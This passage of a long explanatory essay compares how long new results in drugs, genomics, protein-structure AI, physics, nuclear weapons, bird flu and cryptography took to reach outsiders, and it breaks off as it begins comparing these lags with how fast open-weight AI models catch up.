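Early release can also spread errors. In November 2020 a preprint from Egypt reported that ivermectin, a drug against parasites, greatly reduced COVID-19 deaths. The preprint server withdrew it in July 2021 over doubts about the data, after many people had cited it in support of the drug. Peer review might not have caught the problem. *The Lancet* published a peer-reviewed study of hydroxychloroquine in May 2020, and its authors retracted it 13 days later because they could not vouch for the data.

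Many readers then had to wait again, because journals charge for access. From 2008, US law required papers on NIH-funded research to be free to read within 12 months of publication. The NIH now requires papers accepted by a journal on or after July 1, 2025, to be free on the day they are published. This saves readers without a subscription up to a year, but it doesn't shorten the two or three years before publication or help with trials that nobody writes up.

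### The years before generic drugs

When a company invents a drug, it publishes the formula in its patent, so rivals know how to make it long before they may sell it. A US patent lasts 20 years from the day the company applies, and the company usually applies before it tests the drug on people. The time it has the market to itself is therefore

exclusive years = 20 − years from application to approval + any extension

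DiMasi and colleagues (2003), whose study is among those Morris and colleagues list, put the time from the first human tests to approval at 7.5 years. If the company applied for its patent when those tests began, 12.5 years of the 20-year term remain at approval. US law can restore up to five of the years lost to testing and review, but the extended patent may not run beyond 14 years after approval. This calculation therefore gives 12.5 to 14 years, close to the 12 to 14 that studies of actual drugs usually find.

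Some companies hold off competition for much longer by adding patents on doses, devices and manufacturing methods. The arthritis drug Humira went on sale in the US at the start of 2003 and faced no competing version there until January 2023. European patients had competing versions from October 2018. The drug was the same, so the extra four years in the US came from patents and related settlements, not safety concerns.

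Basic patents are harder to judge because the first company's years of exclusive sales help pay for the evidence that generic makers later rely on. The maker of a generic drug doesn't repeat the original trials and only has to show that its pill delivers the same ingredient to the blood in the same way.

### Which delays protect patients?

The 7.5 years of human testing have the clearest justification. In September 1960 a company asked the FDA to approve thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better safety data. By the end of 1961, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected around 10,000 babies worldwide but few in the US.

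Even so, a programme can take years longer than its trials need. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application*, published in June 2020, asked how the familiar 17-year lag might be cut to 17 months. Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December, less than 11 months after scientists had published the virus's genome. Vaccine makers still ran trials with tens of thousands of volunteers, but they saved time by overlapping stages that normally follow one another. Governments also paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. The 11 months exclude decades of earlier research on the method, but they suggest that much of an ordinary programme's time is spent waiting for money and permission.

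Regulators can also move part of the testing to after approval. Patients then get the treatment sooner but wait longer to learn how safe it is. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, found many of these later studies behind schedule or overdue. Companies usually publish the studies they finish. RAPS, a society for specialists in regulation, reported in 2026 on a study in which 88.2 percent of the completed trials had published results. The share was lower for safety trials (75 percent) than for trials of whether the product works (94.4 percent).

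Adopting a proven treatment slowly rarely adds to the evidence, and neither does leaving a finished trial unreported. Fear of misuse explains very little of the delay in medicine, where cases like the bird flu papers are rare.

To illustrate what shorter delays could be worth, Morris and colleagues use a study of British heart research that two of them had worked on. With a lag of 17 years, the health benefits alone equaled a yearly return of 9 percent on the money spent. The return would be 13 percent with a lag of 10 years and 6 percent with a lag of 25 years.

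### Celera's genes

Sometimes an outside group produces an open version itself instead of waiting for disclosure. In the late 1990s two teams were sequencing the human genome. The publicly funded Human Genome Project put its data online within about a day. Celera, a private company, published a draft in 2001. Academics could use Celera's data for free but not redistribute them, and anyone who wanted to develop a product had to negotiate a licence.

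These conditions mattered only until the public project sequenced the same gene, because anyone could then use the public version instead. The public project finished in 2003, so Celera's conditions restricted the use of any gene for two years at most.

Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, used this history to measure how restricted access affects later research. For each gene, she counted the scientific papers that linked it to a human trait or disease, and checked whether anyone had developed a diagnostic test based on it. She then compared Celera's genes with genes that the public project had sequenced in the same year.

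Williams also followed Celera's genes over time to see whether research on them increased once they became public. She did this because the public project may have sequenced the most promising genes first, in which case Celera's genes would have attracted less research anyway. Across her methods, Celera's conditions reduced later research and product development by about 20 to 30 percent, and the shortfall lasted for years after the genes had become free to use.

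This is a loss for Celera's genes compared with others, not necessarily for science as a whole. Some researchers who avoided a Celera gene probably worked on a public one instead, so the difference probably overstates the total loss.

The result also doesn't apply to every kind of exclusive right. Sampat and Williams (2019) compared genes in successful and unsuccessful patent applications and found that patents had no important effect on later research, possibly because researchers often ignore patents, whereas they could not get Celera's data without accepting its terms.

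### AlphaFold 3

Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* on May 8, 2024. Its predecessor predicted the shapes of proteins, and the new model also predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including DNA and possible drugs. The paper described the method in detail, but DeepMind did not release the code or weights with it. Scientists could use the model only through a website that limited daily predictions and barred commercial work. More than a thousand scientists signed a letter of protest, and DeepMind promised to release the code within six months.

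Other groups had already started to rebuild it:

| Release | Date in 2024 | Time after the paper | Who could use the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelixFold3 (Baidu) | late August | under 4 months | non-commercial users |
| Chai-1 (Chai Discovery, a US start-up) | September 9 | 4 months | non-commercial users at first |
| AlphaFold 3 (DeepMind's own release) | November 11 | 6 months | academics, on request |
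| Boltz-1 (MIT) | mid-November | 6 months | anyone, including companies |

Chai Discovery reported that Chai-1 placed drug-like molecules correctly in 77 percent of cases on a standard test, against 76 percent for AlphaFold 3. Chai-1 thus matched AlphaFold 3 on that test two months before DeepMind released AlphaFold 3. Chai Discovery had help from DeepMind's published description of the model and from a public archive of protein structures that scientists had been adding to for half a century.

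The wait differed for universities and drug companies. A university laboratory could download a comparable model after about four months and DeepMind's original after six. A drug company still could not use DeepMind's weights in November, but within days it could download an alternative, Boltz-1, along with the code needed to train that model further on its own data.

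## How soon do outsiders see new physics results and data?

Outside classified work, physicists often post a finished paper online weeks or months before a journal publishes it, and anyone can read it almost at once. Outsiders may wait much longer for a result that its discoverers are still checking. A large collaboration kept the first detection of a gravitational wave private for 150 days, and one of the two teams that found the Higgs boson kept its main result private for 19 days. The data behind a discovery can become public immediately or stay closed for ten years.

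### From the post to arXiv

Long before the internet, physicists mailed one another paper preprints. A copy could take weeks or months to reach a reader overseas, according to *Physicists Thriving with Paperless Publishing*. The system was also unfair, because early access depended on a physicist's workplace and seniority.

Around 1990 the physicist Joanne Cohn began emailing preprints to colleagues, but the files soon overfilled their mailboxes. According to *On how the Cyberspace arose to fulfill theoretical physicists' needs* (2017), Paul Ginsparg of Los Alamos National Laboratory solved this on August 14, 1991, by opening a central repository, later named arXiv. In *Preprint Déjà Vu* (2017), Ginsparg recalls that he planned it to last about three months, until the paper system caught up, and expected around a hundred articles a year. Physicists sent 27 in the first month. By 2014 arXiv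 had expanded into other fields and held a million papers. Medicine's main preprint server opened almost 28 years after arXiv.

arXiv lets outsiders read a paper before a journal publishes it, but the time this saves varies, partly because authors choose when to post. Lisa Randall and Raman Sundrum posted a well-known paper on extra dimensions on May 4, 1999, and *Physical Review Letters* published it 174 days later. The two papers on the discovery of the Higgs boson reached arXiv on July 31, 2012, and appeared 48 days later in a journal issue dated September 17. The paper on the first detection of a gravitational wave appeared on arXiv the day the journal published it, so arXiv saved no time. These three cases don't establish an average.

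### 150 days with a gravitational wave

LIGO's two detectors, one in Washington state and one in Louisiana, use lasers to measure tiny amounts of stretching in space. On September 14, 2015, a signal passed through both. LIGO Magazine's *First detection!* (2016) gives an hour-by-hour account. Software flagged the signal about three minutes after it arrived. A second program then wrongly rejected it as a glitch, but staff reversed the rejection within two and a half hours.

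Many LIGO members suspected a drill, because LIGO had twice let a few members secretly plant a false signal to test everyone else. In 2010, the others had written a paper and voted on it before learning that the signal was false. So Mike Landry, a scientist at the Washington site, asked the colleague in charge of planting signals there whether he had planted one, and learned that he had not.

The collaboration then set out to exclude every other explanation. Whitcomb (2016), in *Report of the Detection Committee*, lists what its members checked:

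- **The instruments.** Both detectors had been running steadily for hours, and the signal showed up in both light sensors at each site.
- **The surroundings.** No disturbance came close to the strength needed to imitate the signal. (Two scientists had been disturbing the Louisiana detector on purpose that night, but they drove away less than 20 minutes before the wave arrived.)
- **Tampering.** Staff read the most critical control code line by line and searched for suspicious logins. They could not completely exclude a rogue program that had erased itself, but this would have taken a conspiracy of trusted experts.
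- **Chance.** Several search programs found the signal independently. One estimated that noise would imitate it less than once in 200,000 years.
- **Other telescopes.** Partner astronomers received maps of the likely source after about three days and found nothing, as expected for black holes.

Burtnyk (2016), in *LIGO Celebrates First Anniversary of Historic Gravitational Wave Detection!*, gives most of the later dates, which show where the time went:

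| Period | Days | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| September 14 to October 5 | 21 | First checks and first full search results |
| October 5 to January 21 | 108 | Detailed analysis, reviews and writing |
| January 21 to January 28 | 7 | Review by the journal's referees |
| January 28 to February 11 | 14 | Preparing the announcement |

The journal's review took less than 5 percent of the total wait. By Burtnyk's account, LIGO had ruled out every other explanation within three or four weeks, so most of the wait came after its members were convinced, while they worked out what had made the wave and wrote a dozen papers. Some checking also continued, and on January 18 Whitcomb noted that some software reviews had only just finished and that two search programs still calculated the odds of a false alarm differently.

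LIGO could probably have announced the signal by November if it had been willing to say less about the source. Since 2019, LIGO and its partners have routinely sent out public alerts minutes after a detection, with the time and estimated position of the source. The first detection was harder to announce quickly because nobody had confirmed one before, and LIGO had little background data to compare it with, since the signal arrived before the observing run had officially started.

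Rumours reached outsiders much earlier than the evidence did. On September 25, 11 days after the signal, the cosmologist Lawrence Krauss tweeted about a possible detection. In Scientific American's *Has Giant LIGO Experiment Seen Gravitational Waves?*, published that month, he gave the rumour a 10 to 15 percent chance of being right. LIGO said only that it was analysing its data. By January 11 a physicist's blog had named the source as two merging black holes, according to Scientific American's *Gravitational Wave Rumors in Overdrive*. The blog was correct a month before the announcement, but readers could not tell whether the signal was real, a drill or a mistake. National Geographic's *Gravitational Waves Were the Worst-Kept Secret in Science* (2016) called such leaks irresponsible for that reason.

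### Looking for the Higgs boson with part of the data hidden

ATLAS and CMS are the two large general-purpose detectors on the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Each has its own team. In December 2011 both teams reported a slight excess of collisions that might have produced a Higgs boson. ATLAS's excess had a significance of 2.8 sigma, below the 5 sigma that particle physicists require to claim a discovery. Random variation alone would reach 5 sigma about once in 3.5 million tries.

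The hint created a risk of bias, because analysts who knew where the bump was might unintentionally choose methods that made it bigger. Rao (2022) explains in *Discovering the Higgs boson* that the teams therefore worked blind on the 2012 data. They tuned their methods on mass ranges where earlier searches had excluded the particle, and did not look at the remaining range until the methods were final.

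New collisions began on April 5, 2012. CMS planned to look at its results on June 15, once internal committees had declared each analysis ready. That day the excess in one of the two most important channels passed 4 sigma. From then on the team could add new data but not change its methods. According to CERN Courier's *Inside story* (2012), CMS ran each of its five main analyses independently at least twice, and their combined result reached 5.0 sigma. CMS and ATLAS both announced a new particle on July 4.

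CMS held its result for 19 days, compared with LIGO's 150. It could move faster because it had done most of the checking before it looked at the result and knew what it was searching for. A major conference the week of the announcement also gave it a deadline. The teams also limited their claim to a particle "compatible with the Higgs boson", and CERN waited until March 2013 to call it a Higgs boson.

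The two teams also kept their results from each other, so that each could test the other. Symmetry's *When was the Higgs actually discovered?* reports that only the two spokespeople and a few senior managers knew both results. Most CMS physicists therefore learned ATLAS's result when the public did. The teams were less successful at keeping their results from outsiders. In Preposterous Universe's *Unblinding the Higgs*, the physicist Sean Carroll traces that June's rumours to CMS's internal meetings.

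### Why scientists get their data first

A proprietary period is a fixed time during which only the scientists who collected the data may use the data. Its usual purpose is to protect their credit for the work. An astronomer may spend years on an idea and months on a proposal for telescope time, and without a proprietary period a faster group could take the data from the archive and publish first.

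A second reason is that new data must be prepared for release. LIGO Laboratory's *LIGO Data Management Plan* (2025) says that members first calibrate the data, mark unreliable stretches and remove noise. It adds that they also pursue their own research in the meantime, so preparation doesn't account for the whole delay.

Exclusive access can also be a reward for building an instrument. The Rubin Observatory in Chile, which repeatedly photographs the whole southern sky, gives data rights to all scientists and students in the United States and Chile. In other countries, only named members of teams that contribute to the project have data rights, according to Rubin Observatory's *Data access*.

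The default rules at the end of 2026 differ widely:

| Facility | Wait for outsiders |
|---|---|
| Hubble Space Telescope | 6 months, or none for programmes of 75 orbits or more |
| James Webb Space Telescope | 12 months, or none for programmes of over 130 hours |
| LIGO and its partners | Minutes for alerts, until publication for data around a detection, 13 to 27 months for the rest of the latest run |
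| Rubin Observatory | None for alerts, 2 years for images and annual releases |
| Large Hadron Collider | About 5 years for the first data, 10 or more for all of it |

The first two rows come from *HST Proposal Categories* and *JWST Key Policies*, both from the Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI), which runs the selection of observations for the Hubble and Webb telescopes. A team can give up some or all of its exclusive time with Webb data.

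Outsiders have been getting LIGO's data sooner. Data from its first run came out two years after the run ended. The latest run ended in November 2025. *Strain data release schedule for O4 and future runs* (Fairhurst, Shawhan and colleagues, 2024) lists the last block of its data as due on December 16, 2026, about 13 months after the run ended. Starting with the next run, LIGO will release each year's data 24 months after that year began, so the data will be between one and two years old when it comes out.

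CERN promises to start releasing research-quality LHC data about five years after collection and to release all of it by the time each experiment closes. Each team sets its own schedule within those limits. ATLAS's *CERN Open Data Policy* says the experiment releases a quarter of a run's data five years after the run ends. *LHC Open Data* (Sarpis, 2024) says LHCb, a smaller experiment, releases half after five years and the rest after ten.

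Outsiders don't always get access to data when a proprietary period ends. The Rubin Observatory expects its data to become fully public after two years, but it serves data only to people with data rights. In 2020, O'Mullane noted in *Distribution of Rubin Observatory data outside the data rights community* that the construction project had no mandate to serve anyone else, although commercial cloud companies could probably do so.

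### Should the proprietary period end?

In August 2022 the White House announced a policy of open access to publicly funded research, and NASA began to consider ending the year of exclusive access that researchers get to their data from the Webb telescope. NASA wanted to cut the period to six months first, according to Horizons' *No more data protection for the James Webb Space Telescope?*. Supporters argued that immediate access would be fairer and would help the public that pays for the telescope.

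An essay quoted in Slashdot's *NASA's Plan To Make JWST Data Immediately Available Will Hurt Astronomy* argues that without the exclusive period, astronomers who proposed an observation would have to work very quickly to avoid losing the credit, so checking their results carefully would put their careers at risk. Small groups and people with heavy teaching duties would probably be affected most, because they take longest to analyse their data.

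In the Webb telescope's fifth-year programme, Large and Treasury projects, which have no exclusive period by default, account for more than 2,275 of about 8,000 hours, according to *STScI Announces the JWST Cycle 5 General Observer Program* (2026). Astronomers evidently still want telescope time on those terms. But big projects usually have big teams, which can work fast, so this is weak evidence of how a student with ten hours of data would fare.

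So far the opponents have kept their proprietary periods. Webb's default is still 12 months in the rules for proposals due in September 2026. NASA could not have changed it alone, because its agreements with the European and Canadian space agencies specified one year. The US National Radio Astronomy Observatory has doubled its usual maximum from 12 to 24 months, according to its *Proprietary Periods and Observational Data Access*.

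### Reading a result and repeating it

Theorists can usually check a new theory paper by hand or with a computer, but experimental results can be much harder for outsiders to check. Two students could rebuild GPT-2 from OpenAI's paper for about $50,000, but no reader of the Higgs papers could build another LHC. The independent check on CMS's result came from ATLAS, another experiment at the same collider, and no other machine could have provided one.

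Telescope time is also scarce. Astronomers submitted 2,900 proposals for Webb's fifth year, a record according to Universe Today's *Demand for JWST's Observational Time Hits A New Peak*. STScI selected 225 of them, or about one in 13. Repeating someone else's observation is even harder, because anyone who requests the same target, instrument and settings with a similar exposure must justify the duplication.

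Public data let outsiders repeat the analysis, even though they cannot repeat the measurement. The LIGO Scientific Collaboration reports that researchers outside the LIGO collaborations have found further sources of gravitational waves in released data, and that LIGO's public archive now hosts their catalogues. But LIGO mainly releases the finished record of how space stretched, which comes to about 10 terabytes a year. Its two detectors together record about 1,500 terabytes a year, from some 250,000 channels each. Outsiders can therefore look for signals that LIGO missed, but they cannot redo most of the checks that convinced LIGO its first detection was real.

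## How long has dangerous research in physics and biology been kept from the public?

Scientists and governments sometimes withhold a finding because they fear what others would do with it. The secrecy has lasted from a few months, for two bird flu papers in 2012, to almost 28 years, for a cryptographic method that British intelligence discovered. Capable outsiders often matched the secret work long before the secrecy ended. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and American academics rediscovered the British method within about seven years.

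### Physicists try to keep fission quiet

In December 1938 German chemists found that a neutron, a particle found in atomic nuclei, can split a uranium nucleus. Niels Bohr and Enrico Fermi announced this to American physicists on January 26, 1939, according to AIP's timeline *Nuclear Fission*. If each split released more neutrons, those could split more nuclei and start a chain reaction, possibly an explosive one.

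Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. According to his recollections in *The Intellectual Migration*, he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris on February 2, 1939, proposing that physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if fission released neutrons.

According to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), Szilard's letter promised a cable if the Americans agreed on any steps, but weeks passed without one. On March 16 the French team published its finding that fission releases neutrons. Fermi's group at Columbia University had found the same thing. Fermi disliked secrecy but agreed to follow the majority, and they asked the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to hold the group's papers.

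On March 31 Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a fuller plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Leading British physicists promised to help, a rival group in Washington agreed to cooperate, and Bohr went along despite his doubts.

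The French refused to join the pact in early April. Joliot-Curie believed in open science, and the team thought a bomb was many years away. They also doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, which, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. If another laboratory broke it, the French could lose credit and money for further work. An American news release had also wrongly reported that their result merely confirmed an earlier American one. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, Smyth instead attributes the refusal to a letter that the *Physical Review* had received before all the Americans joined the agreement.

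The Columbia group then released its own papers after a delay of only weeks. On April 22 the French published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and the French work may have prompted Soviet scientists to write to theirs.

Secrecy worked better in 1940, after war had begun in Europe. That spring, Columbia persuaded Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that a cheap, common material would work in a nuclear reactor. German scientists mismeasured the same property and chose a rare material instead, which they could never get enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure could conceivably have changed the course of the war. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a case study of Szilard by a research institute concerned with AI risk,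 concludes more cautiously that his efforts probably slowed the German project but may not have mattered much, because Germany fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

In June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a paper by two Berkeley physicists who hadn't noticed its relevance to weapons. Protests from as far away as Britain strengthened the case for a committee that Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had proposed in April (according to Smyth) or around the start of June (according to Weart). Journal editors agreed to send Breit's committee every paper on fission. The committee approved harmless papers for publication and circulated the rest to a limited number of scientists. Within a few weeks, it controlled all American publication on fission without any government order, well over a year before the United States entered the war.

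### What the public learned in 1945 and 1946

Glenn Seaborg and colleagues submitted two papers on the discovery of plutonium in January and March 1941. The *Physical Review* printed both in April 1946, more than five years later, according to APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024).

That delay ended informally, as letters between three physicists show. On March 5, 1946, the journal's editor, John Tate, told the president of the American Physical Society, Edward Condon, that he was sending 18 withheld papers to be printed. Condon agreed that more delay would only harm research, but wanted Tate to check with others first because of the "spy scare hysteria." Richard Tolman, who had just led the bomb project's declassification committee, replied on April 4 that Tate had no legal duty to consult anyone, though a prudent editor would seek advice. By then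 Tate had warned that it was probably too late to stop the shorter papers.

The public had known about plutonium for eight months when those papers came out. On August 12, 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki and 27 days after the first test, the US government released Smyth's account, usually called the Smyth Report. Wellerstein (2012), in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*, used the report's drafts and letters to trace what the government removed. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme, let basic nuclear physics stay in but cut the weapon's design, the metallurgy and much of the chemistry.

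Groves reasoned that an ordinary scientist could hardly do the metallurgy or chemistry without supplies that only the project had, so he was mostly releasing what outsiders could work out for themselves. He also wanted the report to name more people, because scientists who felt denied credit might reveal secrets while claiming it.

### From the American test to the Chinese one

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on July 16, 1945. The next table shows how long four other countries took to test one, counted both from that test and from each country's decision to build a bomb.

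| Country | First test | Time after the American test | Decision to build | Time from decision to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | August 29, 1949 | 4 years 1 month | August 1945 | 4 years |
| Britain | October 3, 1952 | 7 years 3 months | January 1947 | 5 years 9 months |
| France | February 13, 1960 | 14 years 7 months | December 1954 | 5 years 2 months |
| China | October 16, 1964 | 19 years 3 months | January 1955 | 9 years 9 months |

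About two-thirds of France's lag and half of China's passed before their governments decided to build a bomb. France then took slightly less time than Britain to get from decision to test, though its starting date is debatable because the government didn't order a test until 1958. Each country's lag behind the American test therefore reflects when it started as much as how hard the work was.

The Manhattan Project took three and a half years. According to Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, no country since has built a bomb faster, even though all the later ones knew it could be done.

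Most American forecasts put the first Soviet test too late. In the autumn of 1945 Groves, who knew more about the American project than anyone, gave estimates ranging from five to 20 years. In September 1948 the CIA put the earliest possible date at mid-1950 and the most probable at mid-1953. Physicists with less access to secrets did better. Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, for instance, said in 1946 that it would take about five years. Gordin thinks Groves was right that uranium and heavy industry were the obstacles, but didn't foresee how much of a ruined economy Stalin would devote to the project.

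The Soviet leadership thought its atomic bomb was late. Its scientists had first promised one for 1947, the historian David Holloway says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018).

### Espionage, Hiroshima or uranium?

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, passed detailed information about the bomb to the Soviet Union. The newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* says the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission said in November 1950 that this had saved the Soviets one to two years. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's history of the Soviet project, says that without any intelligence the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952. Soviet spies together therefore saved roughly one and a half to three years.

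Stolen information was useful only if leaders believed it and scientists could understand it. In October 1941 a spy sent Moscow a British report that concluded a bomb was feasible. Nobody acted on it, partly because the German army was approaching the city and partly because Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin didn't order even a small research project until almost a year later. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific leader, was then able to recognise the report as the work of very good physicists because Soviet physicists had been studying chain reactions since 1939.

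British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, so they knew a great deal about the bomb's design without needing spies. Yet Britain took almost two years longer than the Soviet Union to go from deciding to build a bomb to testing one. Knowing how to build a bomb therefore didn't determine how quickly a country could do it.

Hiroshima influenced the Soviet bomb project mainly through its effect on the leadership. In May 1945 Kurchatov's project had perhaps a thousand people, and he and Beria were asking for 400 more. On August 20, two weeks after the bombing, Stalin made the bomb the state's highest priority, and by 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it. Stalin learned little about the physics from the bombing, because Soviet spies had been reporting on the American project for years. But it convinced him that the weapon worked and that the United States could use it to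 shape the peace. No one can say how many years this saved, but the Soviet project had been little more than laboratory research before August 1945.

Even then, Soviet officials didn't know where to get enough uranium. According to Gordin, Groves had secretly gained control of 97 percent of the world's known supply, mostly from the Belgian Congo. American troops also removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany that was due to come under Soviet control. Soviet scientists found another hundred tons there, which Kurchatov thought saved them a year in building their first reactor. About half of the 600,000 people counted in the 1951 figure were mining uranium or looking for it.

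Groves's uranium monopoly did not last, because uranium is fairly common and few people had had reason to look for it before the war. But it delayed the Soviet Union when time mattered most. Hiroshima best explains why the full Soviet effort began when it did. Espionage substantially shortened work that might otherwise have taken six or seven years, but the pace still depended largely on uranium supply and industrial capacity.

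### Secrets that outlived their purpose

Fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy, powers the hydrogen bomb, and physicists hope to use it to generate electricity. American research on controlled fusion began around 1951 and was secret from the start, because a fusion machine might have helped produce material for weapons. By 1958 this worry had faded, according to the Sherwood Fusion Theory Conference's *Sherwood's roots*. Fusion was proving harder than expected, and countries were already publishing designs for ordinary nuclear reactors. Time's *Monster Conference* (1958) reports that a 1955 conference in Geneva had opened up that subject.

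The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union presented their fusion work at a second Geneva conference in September 1958, about seven years after the American programme began. *Fusion divided* (Hof, 2025) describes how scientists discovered there that they had duplicated much of one another's work, using very similar methods, and that all of them had been too optimistic. Secrecy had hidden each country's failures as well as its results from the others, so each could believe that a breakthrough was near.

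The governments made public only the fusion research that used magnets to hold the hot gas. Fusion driven by lasers or particle beams stayed secret because it is closer to the physics of weapons. The United States released some of its laser work in 1972 (Science News, *Declassification Reveals Progress in Laser Fusion*), but most details of the fuel pellets stayed secret until December 1993.

By then Japanese researchers had been publishing their own pellet designs for years, according to *Renewable Energy Groups Covet Fusion's Budget*, a January 1994 newsletter from Fusion Power Associates, which promotes fusion research. American scientists couldn't discuss the same subject with them, and the government had forbidden some to attend international conferences. The review that ended these restrictions had taken over three years, largely because officials responsible for preventing the spread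 of nuclear weapons objected. The Department of Energy said the classified share of the research had fallen from 70 percent to 20 percent. Steve Dean, the president of Fusion Power Associates, called the first figure a gross exaggeration and thought the department was overstating how much it had released.

In its announcement, the department acknowledged that foreign researchers were publishing results that Americans had reached earlier and kept secret, according to Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore's Laser Fusion Program* (1994). Secrecy no longer kept these results from other countries and mainly deprived American scientists of credit for them.

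The hydrogen bomb's basic design dates from 1951, and the US government still treated it as secret in 1979. That year *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article about the design by the journalist Howard Morland. A federal judge blocked publication on March 9 (Warren, 1979, *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*). The magazine argued that the article would not cause the direct and irreparable harm that could justify censorship.

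Other people then published similar material. Parker (2009) recounts in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* that physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator listing public sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, then explained the secret in his own letter, which a Madison newspaper published in full on September 16, according to *Wrestling with Leviathan*. The government dropped its case the next day, 192 days after the first order, and Morland's article appeared in November.

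Some of this may have been leaked rather than rediscovered. The writers said they had used only public information, but officials suspected that scientists at government laboratories had helped them, according to *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks* (Babcock and O'Toole, 1979). The Soviet Union, Britain, China and France had all tested hydrogen bombs by 1968. For at least a decade, secrecy had kept the design from the public and smaller countries, but not from the Soviet Union.

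### Two bird flu papers

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin each made a form of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, the animals usually used in place of people in flu research. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. The groups wanted to learn whether it could start to spread easily between people, and which genetic changes health officials should watch for.

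Two teams studying how H5N1 bird flu could spread between mammals submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature* in the late summer of 2011. On December 20, the US government announced that its biosecurity advisory board had asked both journals to publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The board had no power to order this. On January 20, 2012, 39 flu researchers declared a 60-day pause in such experiments, which ended up lasting about a year.

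The board reversed itself on March 30 after reading revised versions. It unanimously supported publishing the Wisconsin paper in full, and supported the Dutch one by 12 votes to 6. The revised Dutch paper made clear that the virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. The board also heard more about how the findings could help health officials monitor the virus. There was also no workable way to give the withheld details only to scientists who needed them.

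*Nature* published the Wisconsin paper on May 2, 134 days after the board's request became public, and *Science* published the Dutch one on June 22, 185 days after the request became public. Ordinary review would have taken up some of that time. Fouchier had described his result at a conference in September 2011, so the delay did not hide that such a virus was possible. It mainly gave officials time to assess the papers and write new rules for reviewing risky research before it starts.

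### The cryptographers of GCHQ

Two people traditionally had to share a secret key before they could exchange coded messages. Public-key cryptography lets anyone encrypt a message with a key that the recipient has published, but only the recipient can decrypt it. It now protects most internet traffic.

James Ellis, who worked for the British intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in January 1970 that public-key cryptography was possible in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a related one soon afterwards. GCHQ kept all of this work secret.

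Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the general idea in 1976, almost seven years after Ellis had it. In 1977 three researchers at MIT found essentially the same method as Cocks, less than four years after he did. GCHQ didn't acknowledge its discoveries until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

Secrecy kept Ellis and his colleagues from getting credit for two decades after the method itself had become public. The academics wanted to solve the same problem, and the work required little besides mathematics, so they didn't need a spy or a demonstration like Hiroshima to get started.

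### What makes a restriction last

A shortage of materials can delay people who already know what to do, as it did the Soviet bomb builders. Similarly, someone who had read the Smyth Report or Morland's article could not build a bomb without uranium and the factories to process it. Cryptography has no such barrier. Flu research falls in between, because it requires skill and a secure laboratory but far less industry than a bomb does.

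Secrecy is also easier to keep when only a few groups can make the discovery, but one refusal can still end it. According to Weart, only the Paris and Columbia teams were doing the crucial neutron experiment in March 1939, but both believed that laboratories everywhere were working on it. That mistake made silence look pointless. Two days after Szilard asked Joliot-Curie to consider keeping quiet, Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie, without mentioning secrecy, that he was studying fission and supposed every other nuclear physics laboratory was too.

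Breit had several advantages in 1940 that Szilard had lacked a year earlier. He represented a committee of a respected scientific body, and he needed journals in only one country to agree. He promised that withheld papers would eventually appear with their original dates and an acknowledgement of their authors' public spirit. Szilard suggested also paying young physicists who gave up publications, since they had not yet made their names. The war probably mattered most. Ernest Lawrence, who led the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

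An agreement among discoverers to keep quiet has little effect if others can make the discovery without them. GCHQ could silence its own staff but not the mathematicians at Stanford and MIT. Similarly, an AI company that withholds a model can't stop its rivals from building an equal one. In American fission research after 1940, materials were scarce, few groups could do the work, and researchers broadly agreed to keep quiet. The restriction kept the research from Germany, its original target, until the US government began to lift it in August 1945, but it did not stop Soviet spies.

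## How do the lags compare when put on one scale?

Open-weight developers catch up with closed models in less calendar time than generic drug makers, the public genome project or the second nuclear power took to catch up in their fields. But AI also changes faster than those fields did, and relative to that speed, open-weight developers are not unusually close behind.

### Delays that start and end at the same point

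All the delays in a row of this table run between the same two events.

| From | To | AI | Other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
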